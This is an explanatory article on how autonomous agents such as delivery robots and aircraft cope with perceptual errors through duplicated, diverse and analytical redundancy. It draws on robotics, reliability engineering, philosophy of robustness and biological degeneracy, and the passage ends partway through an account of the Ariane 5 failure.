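# Redundancy and robustness to perceptual error in autonomous agents

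## Perceptual error, redundancy and robustness defined

An autonomous agent senses its surroundings and acts on them to pursue a goal, without a person directing each step. Self-driving cars, drones and robot vacuum cleaners are examples. All of them depend on information from sensors and from the software that interprets the sensors' output, and some of that information is wrong. A perceptual error is a difference between an agent's perceptual output and reality. One common protection is redundancy, which in its loosest sense means having more than one way to get the same result. Engineers call a system robust if it still performs well when something goes wrong.

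### One reading, from the pavement to the brakes

The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot's work as a see-think-act cycle. The robot turns raw signals into observations, combines these over time into an estimate of its situation, chooses what to do, and moves, which changes what it senses next.

A knee-high delivery robot carries parcels along pavements at 1.5 metres per second. It has a camera, a lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses), a small radar (which does the same with radio waves), a bumper that detects touch, and encoders that count wheel turns. A steel bollard stands 4 metres ahead.

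The lidar fires a pulse, the bollard reflects some of the light, and the unit measures the round-trip time *t*. The distance is *d* = *ct*/2, where *c* is the speed of light. At 4 metres the round trip takes about 27 nanoseconds, and a timing error of one nanosecond changes the calculated distance by 15 centimetres.

The reading then travels along the data path, where it gets a time stamp, crosses a cable and waits for a program to use it. The parts of a robot run at different speeds. In the drone that Gammelli and colleagues use as an illustration, object detection handles about 30 camera frames a second, while the three-dimensional map updates about twice a second. Every reading is therefore somewhat out of date by the time a program uses it. If the robot is approaching the bollard at 1.5 metres per second, a reading that is 0.2 seconds old overstates the distance by 0.3 metres.

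The next stage is interpretation, in which software sorts the lidar's raw output, a cloud of points, into ground, solid objects and clutter such as blowing leaves. The software estimates that there is a solid obstacle 4.0 metres away. The last stage is action. The robot needs 0.75 metres to stop, and its program applies the brakes when the estimated distance falls to 1.2 metres, which leaves 0.45 metres to spare.

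That margin allows for a fair amount of error. If the lidar reads 0.3 metres too long, or if its reading is 0.2 seconds late, the robot still stops 0.15 metres short of the bollard. With both errors at once, it starts braking 0.6 metres from the bollard and hits it.

*A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (2025) has a compact notation for this route. Leaving faults aside, it amounts to

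$$y = h(z(x, e)) + \nu$$

where *x* is the state of the system, *e* stands for surroundings that nobody measures (lighting, weather, moving objects), *z* is the sensors' output, *h* is the software that turns this output into an estimate *y*, and *ν* is noise. The term to watch is *e*. It enters every reading, and the robot has no separate gauge for it.

### Where errors arise

Gammelli and colleagues define a sensor's error as *e* = *m* − *v*, the measured value minus the true one (this *e* is unrelated to the *e* used above for the surroundings). They define accuracy as 1 − |*m* − *v*|/*v*. A reading of 4.2 metres for the bollard has an error of 0.2 metres and an accuracy of 95%. Precision is how close repeated readings are to one another, so a lidar that gives 4.30 metres every time is precise but inaccurate.

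Errors can enter at any point on the route, and the same bollard yields a different symptom for each.

| Where it arises | Kind of error | What the robot gets, with the bollard at 4.0 m |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Random noise | 3.96, 4.05, 3.98, 4.02 m |
| Sensor | Bias | 4.30, 4.31, 4.29 m |
| Sensor or cable | Dropout | No reading |
| Data path | Frozen or late frame | 4.0 m, and still 4.0 m after the robot has rolled a metre closer |
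| Mounting and settings | Miscalibration | The right distance, but 21 cm too far to the left, because the lidar sits three degrees askew |
| Interpretation | Correct reading, wrong meaning | 4.0 m, which the software discards as blowing leaves |
| Surroundings | A condition that no sensor was built for | In freezing fog, echoes from droplets at 1.4 m and few from the bollard; the camera image is grey and ice covers the radar |

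*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) similarly sorts the faults of cameras, lidars and radars by root cause. Its categories are hardware (dead pixels, an ageing laser diode), environment (fog, glare, radar echoes that bounce off walls and produce ghost objects), calibration, embedded software, and combinations of these. The same physical event can cause faults in two categories. Heat, for example, may bend a sensor's housing, which is a hardware fault, or slowly shift its settings, which is a calibration fault. The software category excludes the program that recognises objects, so it leaves out the case of the leaves, in which every component works to specification and the report is still wrong.

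In ISO 26262, the road-vehicle safety standard that Possenti and colleagues follow, a fault is an abnormal condition that can make a component fail, an error is the resulting discrepancy between a value and the correct one, and a failure is the end of an intended behaviour. The worn diode is a fault, the missing 0.3 metres is an error, and the lost ability to stop in time is a failure. Fog is not a fault in this sense, because nothing in the sensor is broken. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards from equipment that works as designed but is not good enough for the conditions. "Perceptual error" includes both cases, because the robot hits the bollard in both.

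Gammelli and colleagues separate random errors, which no model can predict, from systematic errors, which are reproducible and in principle correctable. Averaging repeated readings reduces only random errors. If the lidar's noise has a standard deviation of 5 centimetres, the average of 25 independent readings has a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, but a bias of 30 centimetres stays the same however many readings are averaged. The two kinds of error are harder to tell apart on a moving robot. The textbook's example is a sonar, which measures distance with sound. Its errors may scatter evenly around the true distance until it meets a material that reflects sound coherently, and then it tends to overestimate. An engineer who measured the scatter in a laboratory and assumed a bell curve would have the wrong error model for that material.

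How easily an error can be detected matters as much as its size. *Tureis* (2026), on smart-home sensors, separates fail-stop faults, which shut a sensor down, from faults that leave it running but delivering wrong data. If *x*[*k*] is the correct reading at step *k* and the fault begins at step *τ*, a stuck sensor returns a constant *s*, a noisy one returns *x*[*k*] + *ε*[*k*], and a drifting one returns *x*[*k*] + *d*(*k* − *τ*), where *d* changes steadily in one direction. Drift is hard to detect early because its first steps are smaller than the noise. *Sensor Failure Detection for Jet Engines Using Analytical Redundancy* (Merrill, 1984) makes a related distinction between hard failures, which are large or out of range, and soft failures, which are small or gradual. For example, a lidar reading of 4,000 metres is easy to reject, but an incorrect reading of 4.3 metres can look like a correct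 one.

Even a dead sensor can look healthy. For the wheel-speed sensors of heavy mobile robots, *Fault-Tolerant Control for System Availability and Continuous Operation* (2025) has a single formula:

$$\omega = (1 - \epsilon)\,\omega_a + \epsilon\,\omega_{\text{sat}}$$

Here *ω* is the reported speed, *ω<sub>a</sub>* is the actual speed, and *ε* runs from 0 (accurate) to 1 (no connection with the wheel). At *ε* = 1 the reading is stuck at *ω*<sub>sat</sub>, and if that value is zero, the table in the paper lists the sensor as giving no signal. A reading of zero can therefore come from a stopped wheel or a failed sensor, and the robot needs another source of information about the wheel to tell which.

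### Four things called redundancy

A modality is a kind of sensing based on one physical process, such as light for a camera, laser ranging for a lidar, radio ranging for a radar or touch for a bumper. A channel is one complete route from the world to an estimate, including the sensor and the software. Two programs that read the same camera are not two full channels, because they share a sensor.

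**Duplication** is redundancy through copies, such as a second lidar of the same model beside the first. Merrill calls it hardware redundancy, meaning several sensors that measure the same variable. A major advantage is not needing a theory of how sensors fail. When two like sensors disagree by more than their normal noise, at least one of them is wrong, whether the failure is hard or soft. With only two copies, however, the disagreement does not show which sensor to distrust. Merrill also cited cost and weight as drawbacks of duplication in jet engines, and both are drawbacks for a small battery-powered robot too.

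**Diverse redundancy** consists of different mechanisms whose functions partly overlap. The robot's camera can estimate the distance to the bollard from its apparent size, and the lidar can estimate it by timing a reflection. Both give about 4 metres, using methods that share little physics. Biologists call this degeneracy, a term that does not imply decay here. Edelman and Gally (2001), in *Degeneracy and complexity in biological systems*, define it as the ability of structurally different elements to perform the same function or yield the same output. They cite the genetic code and the immune system as well-known cases.

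The biologists' vocabulary can mislead an engineer. Tononi, Sporns and Edelman (1999), in *Measures of degeneracy and redundancy in biological networks*, reserve "redundancy" for identical elements. They use "degeneracy" for different elements that can perform the same function but may give different outputs when the context changes. *Network, degeneracy and bow tie*, a 2010 review of the immune system, gives the example of a twin-engine boat, which has duplication, and a boat with sails and oars, which has degeneracy because sails and oars are each also useful in ways the other is not. Likewise, the robot's camera reads the colour of a traffic light, which the lidar cannot do, and the lidar works in the dark. Their functions overlap only partly, and the case for diverse redundancy rests on the hope that the elements also fail in different circumstances.

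**Analytical redundancy** is a second estimate of a quantity, which the agent computes from a model and other measurements, so it doesn't need a second sensor for that quantity. Suppose the lidar measures 4.0 metres to a bollard and gives the same reading 0.4 seconds later, although the encoders have counted 0.6 metres of travel towards it. Since the bollard does not move, the distance should now be 3.4 metres. The 0.6-metre gap between prediction and reading, called a residual, shows that the lidar frame is frozen.

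The check depends on the accuracy of the model behind it. If the wheels slipped on ice, the slip could explain the residual. Chow (1980), in *Failure Detection System Design Methodology*, illustrated this with two relations between an aircraft's velocity and acceleration. Acceleration is the rate of change of velocity, which holds exactly. Acceleration also depends on velocity through the aerodynamic forces, which engineers know only approximately, from measurement. Chow advised building the check on the relation that the designer knows well. Analytical redundancy also combines well with duplication. In 1978 Deckert reported a technique for NASA's F-8 research aircraft, which carried sensors in pairs. The technique used physical relations among the different types of sensor to identify which member of a pair had failed, and it did so both in simulation and with artificial failures in recorded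 flight data.

**Redundancy in information theory** is the part of a message that a receiver could predict from the rest. It is a property of data, so even the data from a single sensor can be redundant. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Claude Shannon described it as the constraint that a language's statistical structure puts on a text. In English, for example, H has a strong tendency to follow T, and U to follow Q. If all 26 letters were equally likely and independent, each would carry log<sub>2</sub> 26, or about 4.7 bits. Shannon had earlier estimated about 2.3 bits per letter by taking account of patterns up to eight letters long, which makes English roughly 50% redundant. Including patterns of up to 100 letters lowered the estimate to around one bit and raised the redundancy to roughly 75%.

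Lidar data are also redundant. Neighbouring beams usually strike the same surface, so software can fill in one lost beam from the beams on either side. But predictable data need not be correct. A frozen lidar that keeps repeating the same frame has perfectly predictable output, and therefore the highest possible redundancy in Shannon's sense, but after the first frame it gives no new information about the pavement.

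The four kinds of redundancy differ in how well they cope when mud covers the lidar's window. A duplicate lidar on the same bumper is probably muddy too. This would be a common-cause failure, in which one event or flaw makes several channels fail together. (Many diagnostic methods ignore this possibility; *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems*, for example, assumes a single fault at any instant.) The camera, higher up on a mast, still gives a distance. The robot can use its encoders to update the last good estimate for a few metres, as long as nothing new enters its path. Statistical patterns in the lidar data can compensate for a speck on the window, but they are useless once mud covers all of it.

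### Robustness against what, and by what measure

Robustness can be defined as how well a system maintains a specified measure of performance under a specified set of disturbances. Calling a robot robust conveys little unless those disturbances are specified. Chow defined robustness as the relative insensitivity of a system's performance to variations in its parameters and to errors or uncertainties in its model. *Network, degeneracy and bow tie* defines it as the ability to cope with variations in the environment with minimal damage or loss of function. The two definitions cover different disturbances and would also call for different measures of performance, so a usable general definition leaves both to be specified for each case.

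Robustness differs from accuracy under normal conditions, and a detector that is better on one can be worse on the other. In an invented example, two detectors for the delivery robot are each scored by the percentage of scenes in which they are right about whether there is an obstacle within 4 metres.

| Condition | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Clear and dry | 99 | 96 |
| Fog | 70 | 92 |
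| Low sun | 60 | 90 |
| Mud on the window | 50 | 88 |

Detector A is more accurate in clear weather. Across the three disturbances, however, it averages 60%, about 61% of its clear-weather score, while detector B averages 90%, about 94% of its clear-weather score. B is therefore more robust to these disturbances by this measure.

Which detector is the better choice depends on how often the robot meets fog, sun or mud. If these disturb a fraction *p* of scenes, in equal parts, detector A is right in 99 − 39*p* per cent of all scenes and detector B in 96 − 6*p* per cent. The two rates are equal at *p* = 1/11, so a robot that meets such conditions in fewer than one scene in eleven makes fewer mistakes overall with detector A. However, those mistakes will cluster on foggy days, when detector A is wrong nearly a third of the time.

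The ranking also depends on the list of disturbances. If the list included frozen frames, and A checked time stamps but B did not, B might do far worse. The retained share is also unsafe to use alone, because a detector that answers at random with even odds is right half the time in every weather and so keeps 100% of its clear-weather score.

Chow thought that a system that tolerates failures without detecting them inevitably loses some effectiveness in normal conditions. If the robot subtracted 0.3 metres from every lidar reading, it would tolerate the bias in the lidar, but it would also stop early at every bollard and turn back from gaps that it could pass. A second sensor would avoid some of this loss in performance but add cost and weight. Chow also described the alternative of detecting the failure and responding only when it occurs, which requires the robot to have something to check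 the reading against.

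## The argument for several different ways to the same result

Pfeifer, Iida and Bongard (2005), in *New Robotics*, included diverse redundancy among eight principles for designing agents. Under their redundancy principle, an agent's subsystems should overlap in function and rely on different physical processes. Pfeifer and Bongard (2007), in *How the Body Shapes the Way We Think*, explained the principle in more detail and specified that the overlap should be partial. They wanted a robot that keeps working even when its environment changes significantly. They offer the principles as rules of thumb from building robots, so the support for this one is its examples and the reasoning behind them.

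### Ten cameras, three brakes and a robot mouse

For example, a robot with ten cameras stops functioning when the light goes out, while a robot with a camera and a sense of touch can carry on in complete darkness. Pfeifer and colleagues conclude that merely duplicating components does not give useful redundancy. That is too strong as a general rule, because copies protect well against faults that strike one component at a time. If one camera's chip burns out, the other nine still work. The redundancy principle is really about conditions such as darkness, which disable every camera at once.

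Touch is a limited substitute for sight. It gives precise information about position and shape, but only on contact, so a person crossing a dark room has to walk slowly. The delivery robot's bumper has the same limitation. At 1.5 metres per second the robot needs 0.75 metres to stop, but the bumper detects the bollard only when the robot hits it. Stopping distance is proportional to the square of speed, so at 0.3 metres per second the robot needs only 3 centimetres, which a soft bumper can absorb. The bumper can therefore replace the lidar if the robot also slows down.

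Pfeifer and Bongard take their engineering example from aircraft, which can have up to three ways of braking on the runway.

| Brake | What slows the aircraft | What can defeat it | Other use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheels | Friction with the runway | Ice | Manoeuvring on the ground |
| Jets | Engine thrust | Loss of electrical power | Propulsion |
| Parachute | Air drag | Low speed | None |

The aircraft already has wheels and jets, so the overlap between their functions adds little expense. Pfeifer and Bongard consider complete overlap uneconomical because a mechanism that only repeats another's work has to justify its whole expense as a spare. Such a spare can still be worth having. The parachute has no other use, but it is cheap and light, and because it is purely mechanical, it works when the electrical system fails.

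One valid objection is that these mechanisms are not truly equivalent. Air drag falls with the square of speed, so a parachute that brakes well at touchdown gives a quarter of the force at half the speed. Similarly, living cells can make ATP, the molecule that powers most of their work, through two chemical routes. *A probabilistic and context-dependent cell culture modelling framework for regulatory toxicology* (2026) cites these routes as a case of degeneracy, although they differ in efficiency and one leaves lactate while the other leaves carbon dioxide. "The same result" therefore has to mean the same for a stated purpose and within a stated tolerance. For the delivery robot, two distance estimates that differ by 10 centimetres are interchangeable for stopping before a bollard, but not for fitting through a gap with 5 centimetres to spare.

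The third example is the Artificial Mouse, a robot that Hiroshi Yokoi, Miriam Fend and Simon Bovet developed at the University of Zurich. It has vision and a set of whiskers that it can sweep back and forth as rats do. Whiskers can provide detailed information about texture. When a real rat's whisker is attached to a microphone and drawn across glass, wood, fabric or sandpaper, a listener can easily tell the materials apart by the sound. The project studied how a robot could use both senses for tasks such as finding its way through a maze whose walls have different textures. At first the robot has to touch a wall to identify it. Since it also sees the walls it touches, it can learn which appearance goes with which texture, and later identify a wall by sight alone. Pfeifer and Bongard report that this worked in the Artificial Mouse, but they describe the result only qualitatively.

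Here the overlap gives the robot a backup and lets it use one sense to train the other. This training can also pass on the first sense's errors. If a bent whisker made glass feel like wood during training, the robot would learn to see glass as wood too, and agreement between the two senses would then be weak evidence that either was right.

### The argument in five premises

The reasoning behind these examples runs as follows.

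1. The conditions that an agent meets vary, and neither the agent nor its designer can fully predict them.
2. Every mechanism fails under some of these conditions.
3. Different mechanisms fail under different conditions.
4. The agent can tell which mechanism to use at a given moment.
5. The gain from having several mechanisms exceeds their cost.

If all five hold, the agent does better with several different mechanisms than with one. None of them holds everywhere, and the last three are much harder to establish than the first two.

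### Where one simple mechanism is enough

Premise 1, that conditions vary unpredictably, is true of a pavement but not of every workplace. Some of the most elegant machines in Pfeifer and Bongard's book depend on predictable conditions. The passive dynamic walker is a pair of mechanical legs that walks down a ramp with no motors, sensors or control program, using only gravity and the swing of its limbs. It works only on slopes of certain angles and fails on a soft rug. The book's "Swiss robots" sort scattered cubes into heaps, although their only program is a reflex for avoiding obstacles. They fail if the cubes are too heavy or the wrong size, the arena has no walls, or the floor is slippery.

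These machines follow another of the eight principles, cheap design, under which an agent should be simple and exploit the physics of its surroundings. Pfeifer and Bongard argue that cheap design and redundancy are complementary, although they seem to conflict because one calls for fewer subsystems and the other for more. Humans, for example, have several overlapping senses and still let their legs swing forward passively when they walk. A second sense can even simplify the whole agent, because telling textures apart by vision alone may take a lot of computation that a whisker makes unnecessary.

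The reply shows that one agent can follow both principles. How a designer should use room for one more part still depends on how much the surroundings vary. On a fixed ramp, a second mechanism is an unnecessary burden. Variation alone does not justify one either, because if the changes are predictable, an engineer can fit the right mechanism for each. A delivery robot that goes out only in daylight does not need a sensor for the dark.

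Premise 2, that every mechanism fails under some conditions, needs less defence. A camera needs light, a bumper needs contact and a wheel brake needs grip. Even without bad weather, small error rates add up along the route from the world to an estimate. The philosopher William Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, worked this out for chains of scientific reasoning. If each of *m* steps fails with probability *p*<sub>0</sub>, independently of the others, the whole chain succeeds with probability

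$$(1 - p_0)^m$$

so it is always less reliable than its weakest link, unless the other links never fail. The formula applies equally to a perception channel in which any error spoils the result. With five stages (sensor, data path, calibration, interpretation and braking) that each work 99% of the time, the channel works about 95% of the time. Improving the stages helps, but every added stage takes something away.

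Wimsatt's remedy is to add alternative routes in parallel, so that the result is lost only if every route fails. The improvement is large when the routes fail independently and much smaller when they don't.

### Whether different mechanisms fail at different times

For Wimsatt, the main test of whether something is real is whether independent ways of detecting it agree. A person finds the edges of a table in roughly the same place by looking, feeling or tapping. People ultimately take the table to be real because few illusions could affect all the senses so consistently. Dreams and drug-induced hallucinations can involve several senses at once, but they fail a further test because they do not stay consistent over time or between observers.

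The test covers only what more than one sense can detect. Wimsatt connects this limit to an old philosophical distinction between primary qualities, such as shape and size, which a person can both see and feel, and secondary qualities, such as colour and taste, which a person can detect with only one sense. When mechanisms overlap only partly, every function outside the overlap depends on a single mechanism. The delivery robot, for example, can detect the colour of a traffic light only with its camera.

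Agreement between several means of detection is weak evidence if they share a hidden weakness. Wimsatt gives an example from evolutionary biology, in which twelve mathematical models seemed to show that group selection, meaning evolution through competition between whole groups of organisms, should rarely matter. Their agreement looked like strong evidence because the modellers included both sympathisers and sceptics. Michael Wade then found in experiments on flour beetles that group selection could overpower opposing selection between individuals. When he examined the models, he found five unrealistic assumptions, each of which weakened group selection. Every model made at least three of them, and five models made all five. Perception software can fail in the same way. If a robot's camera program and lidar program both treat thin upright objects as clutter, both will report that the pavement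 is clear when there is a bollard on it.

The redundancy principle guards against this by requiring different physical processes, which is a sensible precaution but no guarantee. In *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, Menon distinguishes two senses of independence. Lines of evidence may depend on different materials, assumptions or theories, or they may be probabilistically independent. Menon argues that the first sense, as philosophers usually understand it, is not enough to justify treating agreement as strong confirmation.

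A robot's mechanisms have to fail at different times, and using different physics suggests that they will but doesn't guarantee it. Cameras and lidar use light and radar uses radio waves, yet freezing fog can disable all three at once. Sensors that use the same physics can also fail at different times. For example, a second lidar of the same model, mounted on the mast, would avoid the mud that blocks the one on the bumper. To establish premise 3, an engineer therefore needs to list the conditions that make each channel fail, including those that affect its mounting, power supply and software, as well as the physical process it uses.

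### Choosing between mechanisms

Premise 4, that the agent can tell which mechanism to use, matters more for perception than for action. A pilot on an icy runway does not need to know which brake will work best, because the pilot can use the wheels, jets and parachute together and their forces add up. Conflicting perceptions cannot be combined this way. If the lidar detects a bollard at 4 metres and the camera shows an empty pavement, the average of the two does not describe any real scene.

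The psychologist Egon Brunswik studied how the mind reaches a stable perception from cues that are individually unreliable. A person in a doorway may cast a smaller image on the retina than the observer's finger, yet the observer sees a full-sized person, because the mind takes account of distance. Many cues indicate distance, including the slight difference between the two eyes' images, and they can stand in for one another. Brunswik called this vicarious functioning. He drew it as a lens, in which many rays leave one point and meet again at another. The Brunswik Society (2022) describes the lens as a way to start from various points, take interchangeable paths and reach a single goal.

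In experiments that were part of Brunswik's research programme, B. E. Holaday showed that no single distance cue was indispensable for keeping perceived size fairly constant. The difference between the two eyes' images was enough by itself, yet closing one eye made almost no difference when the usual variety of other distance cues was available.

In a 1957 text quoted by the Brunswik Society (2025), Brunswik set two conditions for good perception. When cues are imperfect, the perceiver must use many of them, and the "hierarchy of utilization" must "follow the hierarchy of validity", meaning that the more reliably a cue indicates the thing in question, the more weight it should have. An agent that meets the first condition but not the second could do worse with an extra sensor than without it, because it may trust a poor reading over a good one.

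Animals can learn such weights to some extent. In an experiment by Brunswik, rats distinguished even fairly small differences in how likely a cue was to lead to success or punishment. But the right weights change with conditions. A robot should trust its camera more than its bumper at noon but less at midnight, so a ranking it learns by day is wrong at night. The robot can easily detect this change because the camera image goes dark, but it would get no such sign from a frozen lidar frame.

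Relying on agreement can also lead an agent to discard real objects. Wimsatt retells an example from the psychologist Donald Campbell about satellite pictures of Mars. Scientists combined several exposures to average out random noise and strengthen faint, fixed features of the planet. The procedure also removed the moon Deimos as noise, because it was in a different place in each exposure. The scientists already knew that Deimos was there, so they were able to adjust the program and recover it. A robot that keeps only what successive readings agree on could lose a running dog in the same way, and it would lack the prior knowledge that helped the scientists. Wimsatt argues more generally that a mismatch between two instruments can reveal something about the object and about both instruments, but only in proportion to what the observer already knows about them.

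Premise 4 is therefore as much about the agent's software and knowledge as about its sensors, so adding a radar does not by itself establish it.

### What the overlap costs

Pfeifer and Bongard write of redundancy in organisms that "there is no free lunch." An extra part takes up space, adds weight, consumes energy and needs genes to specify it. An extra sensor on a robot also takes up space, adds weight and consumes energy, and it has to be bought, calibrated and supported by software.

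An example with invented figures shows how the costs of a second sensor compare with the gain. Suppose that mud blinds the delivery robot's lidar on a fraction *p* of its trips, and that each of those trips ends in a €400 collision unless the second sensor prevents it. If the second sensor prevents nine in ten of these collisions, it saves an average of €360*p* per trip. If it costs 20 cents per trip to buy and run, and its false alarms cost another 10 cents in delays, it pays for itself only if *p* is greater than 0.30/360, or one trip in 1,200. In general, the gain depends on how often the first mechanism fails while the second one works, and designers often have to guess that number. Disagreement about such guesses is part of the dispute over whether self-driving cars can manage with cameras alone.

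Adding parts to make a system more robust can also introduce new ways for it to fail, of which false alarms are a mild example. James Whitacre makes this point in *Degeneracy* (2010), citing a theory called highly optimized tolerance, according to which evolution increases robustness to common conditions while creating rare but potentially devastating sensitivities. The philosopher Tom Nickles makes a similar argument about technology and science itself. As Léna Soler summarises it in her introduction to *Characterizing the Robustness of Science* (2012), any attempt to strengthen a complex system in one respect may make it more fragile in another, and the new failures can be worse than the old ones.

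Nickles is concerned with highly connected systems, such as power grids and nuclear plants, and the argument is weaker for simpler ones. A bumper switch that cuts power to the wheels adds few connections and few unexpected failures. A radar whose software can overrule the lidar adds more, because a ghost echo can stop the robot in the middle of a road. The risk from an added mechanism depends heavily on how much control it has over the rest of the system.

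A less obvious drawback of redundancy is lost coverage, because a sensor that repeats part of another's information could have measured something new instead. Olsson, Nehaniv and Polani used simulated evolution to study this trade-off in *Information Trade-Offs and the Evolution of Sensory Layouts*. Their agent was a square of 10 × 10 positions that moved across a 200 × 200 pixel image. Evolution determined where on the square its ten light sensors sat. Each sensor recorded the brightness of the pixel beneath it for 4,000 time steps.

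To score a layout, Olsson and colleagues used the entropy *H*(*X*), which is the average uncertainty about a sensor's reading *X*, and the conditional entropy *H*(*X*|*Y*), the uncertainty that remains once another sensor's reading *Y* is known. Redundancy between two sensors is their mutual information, *I*(*X*;*Y*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X*|*Y*). Novelty is the information distance, *d*(*X*,*Y*) = *H*(*X*|*Y*) + *H*(*Y*|*X*). The score of a set of sensors *S* adds these up over all pairs, with adjustable weights:

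$$ic(S) = \sum_{X \in S}\sum_{Y \in S}\big(w_{mi}\,I(X;Y) + w_{im}\,d(X,Y)\big)$$

The experiment used four images: vertical stripes, stripes in two directions, random pixels, and a photograph of rocks on a beach. Each run lasted 10,000 generations. Olsson and colleagues describe weights of 2 for redundancy and 1 for novelty as giving the two equal importance. With these weights, the ten sensors lined up in a single column on the vertical stripes, where they always had the same reading, and clustered on the crossed stripes and the rocks. With weights of 1 and 4, they spread into ten different columns on the vertical stripes and scattered across the body on the rocks. The sensors formed no pattern on the random image under either setting.

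The results show clearly that the best layout depends on the surroundings and on what the score rewards. They show less about redundancy than they seem to. With weights of 2 and 1, the expression in brackets simplifies exactly:

$$2\,I(X;Y) + d(X,Y) = H(X) + H(Y)$$

The score no longer depends on the overlap between the sensors, only on how much each sensor's reading varies. The sensors probably clustered because neighbouring positions had similarly high entropy, not because evolution favoured overlap. This would also explain why almost all layouts had the same score on the random image, where every position varies about equally. The weights of 1 and 4 do reward novelty, so the spreading result is better supported than the clustering result.

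Olsson and colleagues note that if several sensors could share a position and mutual information were the more important term, all ten would end up on the same spot. Ten copies of a sensor can average out noise, but all would be useless in the dark. Sensors with nothing in common would leave the agent unable to find spatial structure in what it sees, such as the flow of an image as it moves. Since all ten sensors were of one kind, and the score included neither faults nor a task, the experiment does not show how much diverse redundancy would help an agent perform a task.

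### The evidence from biology

Organisms face all these drawbacks, yet they have many overlapping mechanisms. Edelman and Gally argue that degeneracy is present at every level of biology, from genes and cells to whole systems and populations. In the genetic code, 64 three-letter codons specify only about twenty amino acids, so several codons can specify the same one. Whitacre describes a family of yeast genes whose proteins normally have separate roles in development but can replace one another when the cell changes how much of each it makes. Cells can also process glucose through two pathways that can substitute for each other even though their overall effects differ.

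Edelman and Gally also make the stronger claim that degeneracy is both necessary for natural selection and an inevitable result of it. It is necessary, they argue, because selection needs variation, and organisms need to survive while they vary. If two different components do the same job, a mutation in one may do no harm, and because the components differ, the change may turn out to be useful when conditions change. Degeneracy is inevitable, in their view, because genes duplicate and the copies drift apart, or unrelated structures come under pressure to do similar work, and both processes produce components whose functions overlap only in part.

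Whitacre adds a mechanism by which partial overlap can protect a whole system. Suppose there are three tasks, A, B and C, and each worker can do two of them. If demand for C rises while A has spare workers, someone who can do B and C moves from B to C, and someone who can do A and B moves from A to B. The surplus at A has relieved a shortage at C, although nobody working on A could do C. If each worker could do only one task, the spare workers at A could not help. Whitacre also reports simulations of genes and proteins in which systems with partly overlapping proteins were robust to mutation and able to reach many new forms. Systems built from duplicates had the same total of protein functions and were also robust, but they could reach few new forms.

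This is evidence that diverse redundancy can work, and that evolution has often kept it. Studies in which biologists delete genes one by one suggest that much of life's robustness is distributed over many different parts and does not come from duplicates, but Whitacre lists the total contribution of degeneracy as unknown. Overlap that helps locally also might not help a large system, since components that behave differently outside their overlap could destabilise it. That did not happen in the simulations, but they were abstract models.

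Nobody knows why degeneracy is so common. Natural selection may have favoured it because it makes organisms more robust. It may be the quickest way for a set of genes to change. Or it may arise by chance, when duplicated genes each lose a different part of their original function and the organism can no longer do without either. In that case, organisms would have many overlapping mechanisms even if the overlap had never made them more robust.

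## Independent errors and shared causes of failure

Overlapping mechanisms are more useful the less often they fail together. Three ordinary channels can make a very reliable system if their failures are independent, meaning that a failure in one doesn't change the chance of a failure in another. But if even a tenth of the failures have a shared cause, the system loses most of that reliability.

### Voting among three channels

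Suppose that the delivery robot has three channels, each of which reports whether there is an obstacle within 4 metres, and that the robot believes the majority. Each channel is wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others. The majority is wrong when exactly two channels are wrong, which has probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*), or when all three are, which has probability *p*³. Together these come to

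$$P = 3p^2(1-p) + p^3 = 3p^2 - 2p^3$$

If three channels err independently and each is wrong 1% of the time, the majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time, a 34-fold improvement. The improvement is larger for more accurate channels, about 330-fold at an error rate of 0.1%. If each channel is wrong more than half the time, the majority is wrong more often than a single channel. The voting program can also fail. If each channel is wrong 1% of the time, a voting program that failed in 0.03% of cases would roughly double the system's error rate.

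When a yes-or-no question is put to several channels, any two that are wrong give the same answer. Wrong distance estimates can differ. If a bollard is 4.0 metres away and two faulty channels report 2.1 and 7.5 metres, there is no majority, but the robot can tell that something is wrong and stop.

### Misses and false alarms

A detector can miss an obstacle or raise a false alarm when the path is clear. The rule for combining detectors determines which of these errors becomes rarer. The table assumes independent detectors that each miss 1% of obstacles and raise a false alarm in 1% of clear scenes.

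| Rule for stopping | Obstacles missed | False alarms in clear scenes |
|---|---|---|
| One detector reports an obstacle | 1% | 1% |
| Either of two does | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Both of two do | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| At least two of three do | 0.03% | 0.03% |

With two detectors, the "either" rule makes misses a hundred times rarer and nearly doubles the false alarms, and the "both" rule does the reverse. Adding a third detector can reduce both kinds of error.

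Clear scenes are usually far more common than obstacles, so false alarms are more of a nuisance than their percentage rate suggests. If 100 scenes in 10,000 contain an obstacle, a single detector produces one miss and 99 false alarms. The "either" rule produces about 197 false alarms but only one miss per million scenes. That trade-off may be worthwhile for a slow robot, which loses a few seconds at each unnecessary stop. It is worse for a car on a motorway, where braking hard unnecessarily can cause a rear-end collision.

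### How a shared cause limits the gain

Reliability engineers use the beta-factor model to describe shared causes. In this model, a fraction *β* of each channel's failures comes from events that strike every channel at once, and the remaining failures are independent. For three channels that vote, the failure rate is approximately

$$P \approx \beta p + 3\big[(1-\beta)p\big]^2 - 2\big[(1-\beta)p\big]^3$$

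With *p* = 0.01 and *β* = 0.1, the shared events contribute 0.001 and the independent failures about 0.00024, for a total of roughly 0.0012. The improvement over a single channel falls from 34-fold to 8-fold, and the shared cause produces four-fifths of the remaining failures.

The first term also limits the improvement to 1/*β*, which is 10-fold here, no matter how many channels there are or how good they are. Five independent channels would give a 1,000-fold improvement, but with *β* = 0.1 they give slightly less than 10-fold. An engineer who has reached this limit gains almost nothing from another channel and has to look for the shared causes of failure.

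The loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket, flight 501, shows what happens when copies share a flaw. On 4 June 1996 the rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds into flight. It carried two inertial reference units, which measure orientation and movement. One was in use and the other ran as a backup, and both had the same hardware and software. The software included a routine from Ariane 4 for aligning the unit before launch. On Ariane 5 it had no purpose after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds.

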